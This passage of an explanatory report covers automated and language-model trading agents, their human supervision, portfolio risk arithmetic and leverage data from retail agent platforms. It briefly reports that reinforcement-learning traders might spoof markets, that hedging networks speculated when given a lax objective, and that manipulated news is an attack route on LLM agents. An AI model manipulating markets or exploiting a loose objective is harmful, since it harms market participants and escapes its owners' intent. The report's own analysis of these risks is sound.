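# AI trading systems and several risks at once: where they fail and how people supervise them

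## How automated trading systems work and how far they act alone

An automated trading system is software that sets at least one feature of a buy or sell order (whether to trade, the price, the size or the timing) without a person deciding it. Banks and investment funds have run these systems for decades, and private customers of several brokers can now run them too. Many firms leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). The FMSB is a private body through which banks and other large firms set standards for the markets they deal in.

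These systems often trade faster than a person can follow, and they can lose money just as fast. A loss can also have several causes at once. For example, a price may fall while the owner holds the position partly with borrowed money, the usual buyers have withdrawn, and other firms are selling the same asset. A system can stay within a separate limit on each of these risks and still lose heavily when they coincide. A common answer is that human traders must supervise the software, but how much they can achieve depends on what the software does at each step and what a person can stop.

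### One trade, from data to record

The trade below is invented, but its steps largely follow those the FMSB describes for a dealer quoting currency prices to clients. A fund's system is evaluating a company's shares, priced at $50 each.

The system first takes in market prices and volumes, the fund's current holdings and perhaps text such as news, and converts them into numbers that the later steps can use. The currency dealer uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to turn news feeds, central-bank data and analysts' reports into scores for market mood. The model is too slow for live quoting, so the dealer keeps it several steps away from any client or trading venue.

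Forecasting models use those numbers to predict a price change, such as a rise of 0.4% by tomorrow. Other models estimate what the trade will cost, including how far the fund's own buying will push the price up. If the estimated cost were 0.5%, the trade would lose money and the system would drop it. Suppose instead that the estimate is 0.1%, which leaves an expected gain of 0.3%.

The next step uses the forecast to set a position size. It needs the share's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its price moves over a stated period. One simple rule divides the amount the fund accepts losing on a typical bad day by the daily volatility. If that amount is $10,000 and the volatility is estimated at 2%, the position is $500,000, or 10,000 shares at $50 each. The fund already owns 2,000, so the system orders 8,000 more. If the true volatility is 4%, the fund ends up with twice the position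 it meant to hold, because the execution software buys the surplus along with the rest.

An execution algorithm breaks that order for 8,000 shares into small "child orders", each with its own price, time and venue, because one large order would move the price. A common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total value of all trades in the market that day divided by the total number of shares traded. To trade near that average, the algorithm spreads the order in proportion to the volume it forecasts. If a tenth of the day's volume is forecast to fall in the half-hour after ten o'clock, it sends 800 shares then. An order router picks the venue for each child order.

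Before a child order reaches the market, automatic pre-trade controls check things such as its price, its size and the position that would result, then either pass it unchanged or reject it. The FMSB stresses the importance of keeping these checks outside the AI, where a bad forecast cannot loosen them. The checks limit the size of a mistake but do not detect one, so an order for 800 shares based on an absurd forecast passes as easily as one based on a good forecast.

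The position record comes last. It uses the market's confirmations of completed trades to keep a running count of what the fund owns, owes and still has on order. That count goes back into the sizing step, so an error in the count can cause further errors. If the confirmation for 800 shares goes missing, the sizing step computes a shortfall of 800 and orders them again.

### Fixed rules, learned components and trading agents

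Very different kinds of software can carry out these steps. In a fixed-rule algorithm, a programmer has written out every decision, and anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do with given inputs. A machine-learning component gets its rule from data. The programmer chooses a type of model and a measure of success, and training sets the model's parameters. The FMSB arranges techniques on a scale rather than drawing a line between AI and older statistics, partly because practitioners disagree about whether machine learning counts as AI. The scale starts with ordinary regression, followed by methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Deep learning and reinforcement learning (adjusting behaviour by trial and error towards a numerical reward) are further along, and generative models such as LLMs are at the far end.

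Where a component sits in the system probably matters more than where it falls on that scale. Firms most often use AI as an input module, which supplies a forecast to ordinary code that does the rest. For example, a VWAP algorithm may use a learned volume forecast, and if the forecast is poor, the fund pays a somewhat worse price for shares it was going to buy anyway. Support tools, such as software that reads a client's chat message and fills in a trade ticket, are further from the market. An order router that uses machine learning to choose venues is closer, because its output is already an action. Each choice is simple, but the router makes a great many of them very quickly, and many firms widely used such routers before the recent advances in AI.

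The FMSB concludes that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the technique. That seems right for forecasting modules. A neural network that predicts volume can do less harm than a one-line rule that sets position size. The conclusion fits LLMs less well, because a model that reads the news takes in text that strangers write. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, treat manipulated news as a separate attack route. Someone can also distort the input of a price regression, but usually has to trade to do it, which costs money.

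A trading agent is an automated trading system in which an LLM chooses the trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop. The software gathers prices, text and sometimes charts, retrieves records of earlier decisions, and prompts the LLM to reason its way to an action. It then turns the answer into an order and stores the outcome for the next round. Conventional forecasting models produce only a prediction. Many agents also divide the reasoning among roles, such as analyst, researcher, manager and trader, with an LLM in each role passing its output to the next. A single exchange of text can then produce both the forecast and the position size, which used to be calculated separately.

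Published trading agents are often less complete than the word "agent" suggests. Wang and Saxena examined the code of the seven designs in their sample that had released it, and found no path for executing orders in any of them. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues count as tested in a closed loop (on past data, in simulation or live), only 47 included explicit transaction costs. In the example above, whether a forecast of 0.4% is worth acting on depends on those costs.

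### What a position can lose

An exposure is the amount a portfolio stands to lose or gain from one source of risk. Exposures can be added up in two ways, because a fund can sell short as well as buy. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. The gross position is the value of everything the fund has bought plus everything it has sold short, and the net position is the value of what it has bought minus what it has sold short.

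Suppose the fund has bought $500,000 of one share and sold short $400,000 of another. Its gross position is $900,000 and its net position is $100,000. If both shares fall 10%, it loses $50,000 on the first and gains $40,000 on the second, so it loses $10,000 overall, or 10% of its net position. If the share it bought falls 10% and the other rises 10%, it loses $90,000. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money. If the fund has $300,000 of its own money, its leverage is 3 based on its gross position, and the $90,000 loss is 30% of that money.

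| Exposure | Source of the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk | Prices move against the position | A 4% fall costs a fund $20,000 on $500,000 of shares |
| Leverage risk | The whole loss falls on the trader's own money | With only $100,000 of its own behind those shares, the fund loses 20% of it in the same fall |
| Liquidity risk | The trader cannot sell quickly without moving the price far | Buyers near the last price want 1,000 shares and the fund has 10,000 to sell |
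| Counterparty risk | The other side of a deal fails to pay or deliver | A crypto exchange goes bankrupt while holding the fund's cash |
| Model risk | A forecast or estimate is wrong | A volatility figure from a calm year produces a position twice as large as intended |
| Software risk | Code or machines fail | A program resends orders that the market has already filled |
| Conduct risk | The system breaks market rules or treats clients unfairly | A program places large orders and quickly cancels them to get its other orders filled |

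The FMSB says that software that learns by trial and error might engage in spoofing, a form of market manipulation, if it has no constraint against doing so.

A fund can estimate its market, leverage and liquidity exposures from its position record. Software risk is much harder to estimate in advance, because the loss from a fault keeps growing until someone or something stops the system. Much the same is true of a wrong model that keeps trading.

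### Approving trades and watching them

A person can supervise a trading system by approving each order before it goes out, or by watching orders or positions build up and stepping in if necessary. If that person is busy, asleep or slow to respond, a system that needs approval doesn't trade, but one that is only watched can keep sending orders.

The terms "human supervision" and "autonomous" are both used loosely. The FMSB reports that AI in wholesale markets, where institutions deal with one another, is not fully autonomous, because independent layers of control surround it and human traders have the final power to intervene. Some of those layers are automatic, since a dealer streaming currency prices to clients all day could hardly approve each one by hand. A system can therefore fit the FMSB's description and still send thousands of orders that no person has checked beforehand, as long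 as someone has set limits, is watching the results and can switch it off.

### Large firms in 2026

In its February 2026 review, the FMSB describes AI as mostly supplying inputs to larger systems, with some uses closer to the market, such as reinforcement learning that adjusts a dealer's prices to clients. The board does not believe generative AI is being used to trade directly, and it does not expect firms to hand supervision over to AI in the near term. The review also includes an illustrative case in which two dealers let learning agents set spreads, order sizes and quotes for corporate bonds with little human input.

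The review is based on discussions with the board's own members. Lambert (2026) notes in *AI in Markets* that the chair of the working group behind it runs an electronic trading group at Bank of America. The review also argues that there is no clear need for separate AI rules at present. Firms that prefer to avoid such rules have some reason to describe their systems as well supervised, so the finding needs an independent check.

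Later sources point the same way. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported that an October survey by the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority found wide adoption of AI among British financial firms but limited use in autonomous trading and execution. A month later, Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, described a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, again with little autonomy. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders expected slow change because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in protecting their jobs, but regulators, a trade body and working traders have different interests, and it would be odd for all of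 them to miss a large shift to autonomous trading at the big firms. Surveys of this kind are weaker evidence about smaller or more secretive firms.

### Retail accounts in 2026

Retail brokers have moved much faster. In *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, called on supervisors to set clear accountability standards before firms deployed trading agents at scale. The next month, the American broker Robinhood opened its platform to such agents.

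Robinhood customers can connect an agent of their choice, which can trade only with the money in a separate account. In its launch statement of 27 May, Robinhood (2026) promised a notification after every trade and a button to disconnect the agent. But in the disclosures below the statement, it warned that the agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and that trading may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit these outside agents, so customers are responsible for watching them.

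Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers in all, according to The Information. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had agentic accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses a day per customer with an agentic account. The tools also supply market data, so not every use is a trade.

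The sums are small so far. Robinhood customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts by late October, according to the company's earnings call as translated by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or roughly $1,700 per customer, using the September customer count. Some accounts may well be empty, since each starts at zero until the customer moves money in.

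Robinhood announced a simpler version in September, with agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The customer approves each trade but can turn that setting off at any time. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight. A customer can therefore go from approving every trade to hardly supervising the agent by changing one setting, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how many customers have done so.

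Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists other companies that offer related services, including the brokers Webull, Public.com and eToro and the crypto exchange Coinbase. It notes that older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE are not among them. Agents on crypto platforms have already traded with real money, but only for a short time.

"Autonomous AI trading" can mean two things in 2026. At a large firm, it usually means a learned component that supplies a number or picks a venue inside a system that has its own controls and is watched by paid staff. In a retail account, it can mean an LLM choosing the trade, with a small sum at stake and only the customer supervising. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the other. The supervision the FMSB describes gives no reassurance about a retail agent running overnight, and an experiment in which an LLM chooses a reckless position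 is weak evidence about a dealer whose LLM only scores the news. Evidence about failures in order handling and position records applies more readily to both, because any software that trades real money needs those parts.

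## How combined risk is calculated and where the sum goes wrong

A fund that runs several strategies needs one figure for how much they could lose together. Adding up their separate risks usually overstates this figure, because some positions gain while others lose. How much the positions offset one another depends on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two returns move together. At 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 one falls whenever the other rises.

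### Portfolio variance

The standard formula gives the variance of the portfolio's profit, which is the square of its standard deviation:

Variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ σᵢ σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the size of position i in dollars (negative for a short position), σᵢ is its volatility, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between positions i and j. The sums run over every pairing of positions, including each position paired with itself, which has a correlation of 1.

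If ten strategies each have a daily standard deviation of $1 million, the variance of their combined profit or loss is a sum of 100 terms. The ten terms that pair a strategy with itself each equal 1, and the other 90 each equal the correlation between two strategies. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance is 10 + 90ρ, and its square root is the combined standard deviation in millions of dollars. That is $3.2 million at zero correlation, $4.4 million at a correlation of 0.1, and $9.1 million at 0.8. Each strategy's own volatility is the same in all three cases, so a limit on it would not reveal the difference.

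Even raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 increases the risk by 38%. A fund with more strategies is more sensitive to correlation, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of strategies. With 100 such strategies, the same increase in correlation raises the standard deviation from $10 million to $33 million.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A standard deviation treats gains and losses alike, but risk managers usually want a figure for losses alone, such as value-at-risk (VaR). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines VaR as the worst expected loss over a set period at a set confidence level. A one-day VaR at 97.5% is the loss that a fund expects to exceed on 2.5% of days, or about six trading days a year. If profits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, this loss is 1.96 standard deviations. For the ten strategies, the VaR is $6.2 million at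 zero correlation and $17.7 million at 0.8.

Value at risk (VaR) at 97.5% leaves out how bad the losses are on the worst 2.5% of trading days, about six a year. Suppose a strategy earns $300,000 on 99% of days and loses $20 million on the other 1%, roughly as a seller of crash insurance might. Its VaR at 97.5% shows no loss. A program that maximises profit under a VaR limit will tend to pick strategies like this one.

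Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the VaR threshold. For the insurance seller, it is nearly $8 million, because the seller loses $20 million on two-fifths of the worst 2.5% of days. For the ten strategies with normally distributed profits, it is $7.4 million at zero correlation and $21.2 million at 0.8. International capital rules now require banks that use their own market-risk models to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level and to scale it for how long positions take to sell, according to BIS. The Basel Committee, which writes those rules, issued an earlier version to account better for rare large losses and illiquid markets. It expected that version to raise capital requirements for market risk by a median of 22% at the large institutions affected, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

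Expected shortfall has gaps too. It is an average, so a fund that loses $8 million on every bad day can have the same expected shortfall as one that occasionally loses everything. A year of data provides only about six days for estimating it. And allowing extra time for a sale does not estimate how far the fund's own selling will push the price down.

### Estimating 124,750 correlations

Ten strategies have 45 pairwise correlations, but 500 shares have 124,750 (500 × 499 ÷ 2). The fund can't observe these correlations directly, so it estimates them from past returns. A year provides about 250 daily returns per share. If two shares are uncorrelated, an estimate from 250 days will fall outside the range from −0.12 to 0.12 about 5% of the time. Across 124,750 uncorrelated pairs, more than 6,000 would appear correlated by chance.

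Statisticians can break a table of correlations between shares into separate patterns of joint movement and measure the strength of each. *Structural Dynamics of G5 Stock Markets During Exogenous Shocks* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of these strengths closely matched what random data would produce. The strongest pattern, the "market mode", is a clear exception. It is the tendency of all the shares to rise and fall together, and it grows sharply in crises.

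The average correlation is much more reliable than any single one, because many of the errors cancel out. That is little help to an optimiser, a program that searches for the combination of positions with the lowest estimated risk for a given return. When there are more shares than days of data, some combinations of long and short positions always have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The optimiser will favour these combinations, even though their real variance is well above zero. A longer history reduces the errors, but it includes years when the shares were related differently, and most of those years will be calm.

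### Correlation in market stress

The average pairwise correlation between US stocks has recently been close to both ends of the ten-strategy example. After the American tariff announcement of April 2025, the 20-day average came near 0.8, the highest since March 2020, according to *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights Week Ended April 25, 2025* (2025) from SimCorp, an investment-software company. SimCorp's *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights Week Ended August 28, 2026* (2026) gives a 60-day average of 0.085, against a long-term mean of 0.29. A 20-day average varies more than a 60-day one, so comparing the two probably exaggerates the swing somewhat.

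In the same August report, SimCorp noted that forecasts of overall market risk were falling even though the volatilities of factors (influences that many shares have in common) were at 12-month highs and in some cases at record highs. Large moves in individual companies were cancelling each other out. If correlations rose again while those volatilities stayed high, total risk would jump even if individual shares became no more volatile.

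A risk model can also be slow to reflect the change. SimCorp's *Equity Risk Monitor Highlights Week Ended November 7, 2025* (2025) reports a diversification ratio, the weighted sum of the stocks' separate variances divided by the forecast variance of the whole index. The ratio fell below 2.5 in April 2025 and had recovered to nearly 4.25 by November. For an index of many similarly volatile stocks, it is roughly one divided by the average correlation, so a ratio just under 2.5 implies a correlation a little above 0.4, about half the 20-day measure for that month. The ratio came from a medium-horizon model, which presumably still gave a lot of weight to the calmer months before April.

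*When Diversification Fails* (Page and Panariello, 2018) used monthly returns from January 1970 to June 2017. The correlation between US stocks and stocks in other developed markets was 0.87 in the worst 1% of months for US stocks and −0.17 in the best 1%. Investors therefore got the benefit of diversification in the best months for US stocks, when they needed it least.

One per cent of that record is only about six months, so Page and Panariello supplemented the extremes with weighted data from the other months. Picking out extreme months can itself distort a correlation, but in their simulations with normally distributed returns, correlations fell towards both extremes, so that distortion can't explain the 0.87. They found the same asymmetry in all seven hedge-fund styles they examined, including funds designed to be market-neutral. This result is more relevant to a fund with ten strategies,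 because those strategies resemble hedge-fund styles more than national stock indices.

*General Equilibrium Amplification and Crisis Vulnerability* (2025) reports a smaller rise. The average correlation between global banks' shares was 0.577 during the 2008 and COVID crises and 0.462 at other times. In the ten-strategy formula, that increase raises the standard deviation only from $7.2 million to $7.9 million, because diversification was already weak at the lower correlation. The average correlation was higher in the recovery from the 2008 crisis (0.514) than in the crisis (0.499), so correlations don't reliably peak during a crisis.

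Hedges can fail in the same way. Many investors hold government bonds because bonds often rise when stocks fall. Acharya and Laarits (2025) found that this pattern held in the first days of the April 2025 tariff shock and then reversed sharply, most of all for long-dated bonds. During the oil shock of March 2026, US stocks, Treasury bonds and gold fell together for four weeks in a row, according to SimCorp's *MAC Monitor Highlights Week Ended March 27, 2026* (2026). Schon's *The limits of diversification* (2026) reviewed the first half of that year and found that oil was the only asset that reduced a model portfolio's total risk. Two months after that review, the correlation between individual US stocks was far below average. A low correlation within one market is therefore a poor guide to the correlation between markets.

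### From a loss to forced sales

Everything so far assumes that the fund can keep its positions after a loss. If it has borrowed money, it may have to sell, and then the outcome also depends on how many buyers there are.

Suppose each of the ten strategies holds $50 million of shares with a daily volatility of 2%, which gives the $1 million standard deviation used above. The fund has $500 million of shares and $100 million of its own money, so its leverage is 5, the most its lender allows. At a correlation of 0.8, a two-standard-deviation loss for the whole fund is $18 million. That leaves it with $482 million of shares and $82 million of its own money, so its leverage rises to 5.9. To get back to 5, it must sell $72 million of shares, four times what it lost, which cuts its holdings to $410 million.

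In a deep market, selling $10 million might lower prices by 0.1%. The $72 million sale then costs the fund another $3 million on the shares it still holds, which forces a smaller sale, and so on. The total loss settles at about $21.5 million. In a thin market, where the same sale moves prices five times as far, it goes like this:

| Step | Forced sale | Price fall caused by the sale | Loss | Own money left |
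|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loss | – | – | $18.0m | $82.0m |
| First sale | $72.0m | 3.6% | $14.8m | $67.2m |
| Second sale | $59.0m | 3.0% | $9.9m | $57.3m |
| Third sale | $39.7m | 2.0% | $5.7m | $51.6m |
| All later sales | $45m | 2.3% | $5.6m | $46.0m |

The fund loses $54 million, which is three times the first loss of $18 million and more than half of its own money. The actual loss would be higher, because the table leaves out the lower prices the fund gets on the shares it sells. Without borrowed money, the first loss would not have forced the fund to sell. That morning, the fund could have passed separate checks of the $18 million against a $20 million loss limit, its leverage against a limit of 5, and its selling costs against normal trading volumes.

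The falling price also causes losses for everyone else who holds those shares. If they have borrowed too, they may have to sell, as many stock-trading funds did in August 2007. Page and Panariello compare such a crash to a burning building that people can leave only by finding someone to take their place inside.

### Risks missing from the objective

A reinforcement-learning system optimises the objective its designers wrote, so it can become very good at avoiding one kind of loss while taking on another that the objective doesn't include.

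*Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated seller of a call option. The buyer of a call option has the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the seller loses money if the share rises far enough. The seller can protect itself by holding some shares. The textbook method, delta hedging, sets the number of shares by how much the option's price moves when the share price moves. François and colleagues instead trained neural networks to choose the number, using 400,000 simulated price paths of 63 trading days each, and tested them on 100,000 new paths.

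Every network aimed to minimise expected shortfall, at confidence levels from 1% to 95%. At 95%, only the worst 5% of outcomes count. At 50%, the worse half counts, and at 1% nearly all outcomes do, including gains. At levels of 85% and above, the networks hedged, and their holdings closely followed the textbook hedge, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. At 50% and below, the correlation was −0.27, and the networks were mostly speculating rather than hedging. They earned about 1.37 more per option than the textbook hedge, on an option that sold for 3.16, but with a much greater chance of an extreme loss.

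The result is worrying because an instruction to minimise the average of the worse half of outcomes sounds cautious, but a stricter risk measure kept the networks hedging. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), a later study of a reinforcement-learning hedger, looked for the same speculative element and found none.

Designers can only penalise losses they have thought of and can simulate. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained an automated market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell an asset and earns the gap between the two prices. Their basic objective penalises the agent for holding a large stock of the asset. But it values any stock left at the end at the current market price, without deducting the cost of selling it in a hurry, and the simulation contains no competing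 market makers. An agent trained this way gets no practice at selling when everyone else is selling too.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Even a complete objective shapes behaviour only in the conditions that training covers. Chen and colleagues trained a standard agent in a simulated market based on real trading data, then changed one feature of the market at a time. The agent's Sharpe ratio (here, average profit divided by its standard deviation) was 38.19 in the stable market and 12.17 when price moves became more violent. Both numbers are far too high to expect in real trading, so only the comparison is useful.

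The average profit was nearly the same in the two markets (1,885 and 1,899 units), but its standard deviation more than tripled, from 49 to 156. Someone who watched only the average would have missed this wider spread. When sellers greatly outnumbered buyers, the agent ended up holding 125 units of the asset on average, compared with 8 in the stable market.

One-sided trading is also the weak point of the market-making algorithms in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026). Their training data contained spells of mostly buying or mostly selling that lasted around 60 orders, and the tests varied the typical length from 15 orders to 240. As the spells grew longer, one algorithm earned less and eventually lost money. The other stayed profitable throughout, though with larger losses in its bad runs.

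*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) used real prices and news. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on data from 2023 and 2024, then traded 21 US stocks through 2025. In one version, an LLM also turned each day's news into scores for the agent to use.

| Period | Sharpe ratio, prices only | Sharpe ratio, with news scores |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 (tariff shock) | 0.01 | −0.41 |
| July–December 2025 (calmer) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

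In the first half, the version with news scores lost 16% and the version without them lost 5%. Yang's explanation is that news about single companies became noise once one large shock was moving everything.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Yang ran each version only five times, the results varied widely between runs, and the differences were not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that the signal was already weak before the tariffs arrived. Yang chose the wording of the LLM's instructions by testing it on news from January 2025, and when the chosen wording was tried on February's news, the scores already had a slightly negative relation to later returns. In the calmer half, holding an index fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.76, higher than that of any version of the agent.

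Many published tests of trading agents also provide little evidence of how the agents would handle conditions they have never met. Of the 80 closed-loop systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only 50 reported splitting their data by time, so that testing used later data than training. Without such a split, a test may contain information from the future.

### What the remedies fix and what they miss

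Developers and risk managers have ways to reduce these errors. For noisy correlations, they often use shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a simpler value, such as the average correlation across all pairs. This removes many of the false relationships that an optimiser would otherwise exploit. But if the data come from calm years, shrinkage pulls every estimate towards a calm-year average.

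A fund can avoid that problem by choosing the correlation instead of estimating it. With a correlation of 0.8, the ten-strategy formula gives $9.1 million. Page and Panariello recommend scenario analysis and measures of downside risk for much the same reason, and they advise against relying on correlations averaged over a whole history. Commercial stress tests don't always choose correlations this way. In *Scenario Analysis* (2026) from MSCI, an index and risk-software company, analysts choose shocks for three economic scenarios, and the model's own correlations then spread those shocks through the rest of the portfolio. If those correlations are too low, the stress test will be too mild. Raising the correlation corrects only the first loss. The forced sales need a separate calculation, with an assumption about how far selling moves prices.

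For learning systems, the equivalent is to train on bad conditions. Bendatu and Lu (2026), in *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout*, generated plausible next-day returns under stress for all the assets in a portfolio together, and trained their agent on those as well as on history. Across 31 sets of US stocks and funds, the Sharpe ratio was at best 76% higher than with other methods, and the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) was at best 53% smaller. Typical improvements would be smaller. This training prepares the agent only for the kinds of stress that the generator can produce.

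Chen and colleagues trained a second agent to allow for errors in its model of the market. When prices were more volatile, its Sharpe ratio was 14.82, compared with 12.17 for the standard agent. When sellers dominated, its ratio was 23.43, compared with 12.88 for the standard agent, and it was left holding 53 units rather than 125. But when orders were less likely to find a counterparty, its average profit was 10% lower than the standard agent's. Chen and colleagues warn that too much robustness can reduce profits in illiquid markets by limiting how often the agent trades.

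Each test in that experiment changed only one condition, so none covered violent prices, one-sided selling and a thin market together, the combination that produced the $54 million loss above. The cautious agent also quoted prices about 8% further from the market price when price moves were violent. That protects a single market maker, but if all market makers did it at once, trading would become more expensive for everyone just when funds needed to sell.

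People don't clearly do better at imagining combined risks. The European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks to start from a fixed loss of capital and work backwards to a geopolitical crisis that could cause it. Just under three months later, war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Only about a quarter of the banks had mentioned a Middle East conflict that closed the strait, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). Some had focused mainly on tariffs, as Risk.net reported in *Crisis?*. However, the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one, and a bank can prepare for an energy shock without predicting which strait will close.

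The other weaknesses the ECB found are harder to excuse. Many banks' stress tests poorly captured how losses and cash shortages worsen each other, which is what led to the forced sales in the example. Some banks were too optimistic in assuming they could keep expanding during the crisis. Many also planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if all the banks take them at once. These findings concern banks' capital plans rather than trading systems, but the staff who write scenarios for a trading system have to imagine the same interactions.

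Knowing that correlations rise in crashes doesn't seem to be enough to prepare investors for it. Page and Panariello point out that most of the studies showing this came out before 2008, and that investors still seemed surprised when it happened that year.

Asness, Israelov and Liew (2011), in *International Diversification Works (Eventually)*, argue that this kind of criticism overlooks the long run. They accept that spreading money across countries fails to protect investors in a short panic, but find that it protects them very well over longer periods, when economic growth matters more than panic. That is a good answer for an investor who has borrowed nothing and can wait. But the leveraged fund in the example has to sell $72 million of shares after its first bad day, so it may no longer own them when prices recover.

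## How language-model trading agents size positions

The fund in the last example had to sell after one bad day because its leverage was 5. In a conventional trading system, a formula or a manager sets the leverage. In a trading agent, it can come from the user's settings, the software around the language model, or the model itself. DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading platforms for AI agents, has published an unusually large record of how this works.

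### From prompt to order

The group's first platform, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and a separate agent traded each one. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' decision cycle.

Users set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, the riskiness of the coins, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write a strategy in plain language, with a priority and an expiry date, but they could not pick trades. Every four or five minutes, the software built a prompt from these settings, market data, the agent's holdings and its recent actions. Every agent used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen, which had to answer with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe. A buy call included the share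 of the available money to spend.

Ordinary code then checked the call. It rejected any trade in a coin outside the permitted 12, any trade the account couldn't afford and any trade above a maximum size. Calls that passed went to the blockchain as orders.

Trade size therefore had two controls, a slider and a maximum. The slider only changed the text of the prompt, but it worked well on average. Agents spent about 2% of their available money per trade at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest. The maximum was set in the code and was the only control that could block a trade for being too large.

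The wording of the prompt affected the agents more than its writers expected. In pre-launch tests, agents treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target, and some kept rebalancing towards it. When the developers moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the agents' written reasoning that cited the fee rose from 3% to 74%.

The group's second platform, DXAP, opened in June 2026 with the same five sliders and strategy text. Its agents trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire and require only a fraction of their value as collateral. Each agent runs on a schedule, every 15 minutes to four hours, or when a trigger it set earlier goes off. It has ten tools and must end each turn by calling one that finalises its decision.

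These agents also use leverage. At leverage 5, a 20% fall in price uses up all the collateral, but the exchange steps in a little earlier. As *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) explains, it liquidates a position once the trader's remaining money drops below a maintenance margin. If that margin is a fraction m of the position's current value, the exchange liquidates a position with leverage L that profits from rising prices when the price has fallen by

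d = (1 − mL) ÷ (L(1 − m))

In DXAP's simulated accounts, the maintenance margin m is 0.4%, so at leverage 5 the exchange liquidates a long position after the price falls 19.7%. If m were 2.5%, it would do so after a fall of 17.9%. Each position on DXAP has its own collateral, so the agent loses only that collateral in a liquidation.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,400 closed DXAP positions from 8 June to 24 July, sorting them into six equal groups by how volatile the asset had been in the 24 hours before the trade. The table gives the paper's figures for hourly volatility, leverage and liquidations. The other columns are calculated from these.

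| Group | Hourly volatility | Daily volatility | Median leverage | A 20% fall in daily standard deviations | Leverage for equal risk | Share liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.308% | 1.5% | 5.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.492% | 2.4% | 5.0 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.703% | 3.4% | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 0.939% | 4.6% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.218% | 6.0% | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.6% |
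| 6 (wildest) | 1.752% | 8.6% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.3% |

The daily figures assume that hourly moves are independent, so their variances add and the daily standard deviation is √24 (about 4.9) times the hourly one. A 20% fall is 2.3 daily standard deviations in the most volatile group and about 13 in the calmest, where it should practically never happen. To keep the most volatile positions as many standard deviations from liquidation as the calmest, the agents would have needed leverage of 5 × 0.308 ÷ 1.752, or about 0.9. At that level the collateral is worth more than the position, so a falling price can't liquidate a buyer.

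The median position was also larger in the most volatile group, at $5,000, than in the calmest, at $3,500. A move of one daily standard deviation was therefore worth about $429 in the most volatile group and $53 in the calmest. To take the same risk in both, a trader would have cut the $5,000 position to about $600.

The median return fell from −0.11% in the calmest group to −0.98% in the most volatile. Liquidations don't explain the whole drop, since the median still fell from −0.09% to −0.54% without them. When Barton and colleagues applied one fixed exit rule to every position, entries in volatile markets did about as well as entries in calm ones. This suggests that the agents handled their trades worse in volatile markets but did not choose worse ones.

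The liquidation rates don't fit the simple arithmetic very closely, though. They jump between the first group and the third and then level off, even as volatility more than doubles again. Holding times are also short, with a median of about two hours in a four-day sample from August. Over two hours, a 20% fall is about eight standard deviations even for the most volatile assets. Many of the liquidated positions were presumably held for longer or used more leverage than the median, or were caught by sudden jumps. Constant leverage is still a clear mistake, but it is probably only one cause of the liquidations.

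### Leverage as a setting

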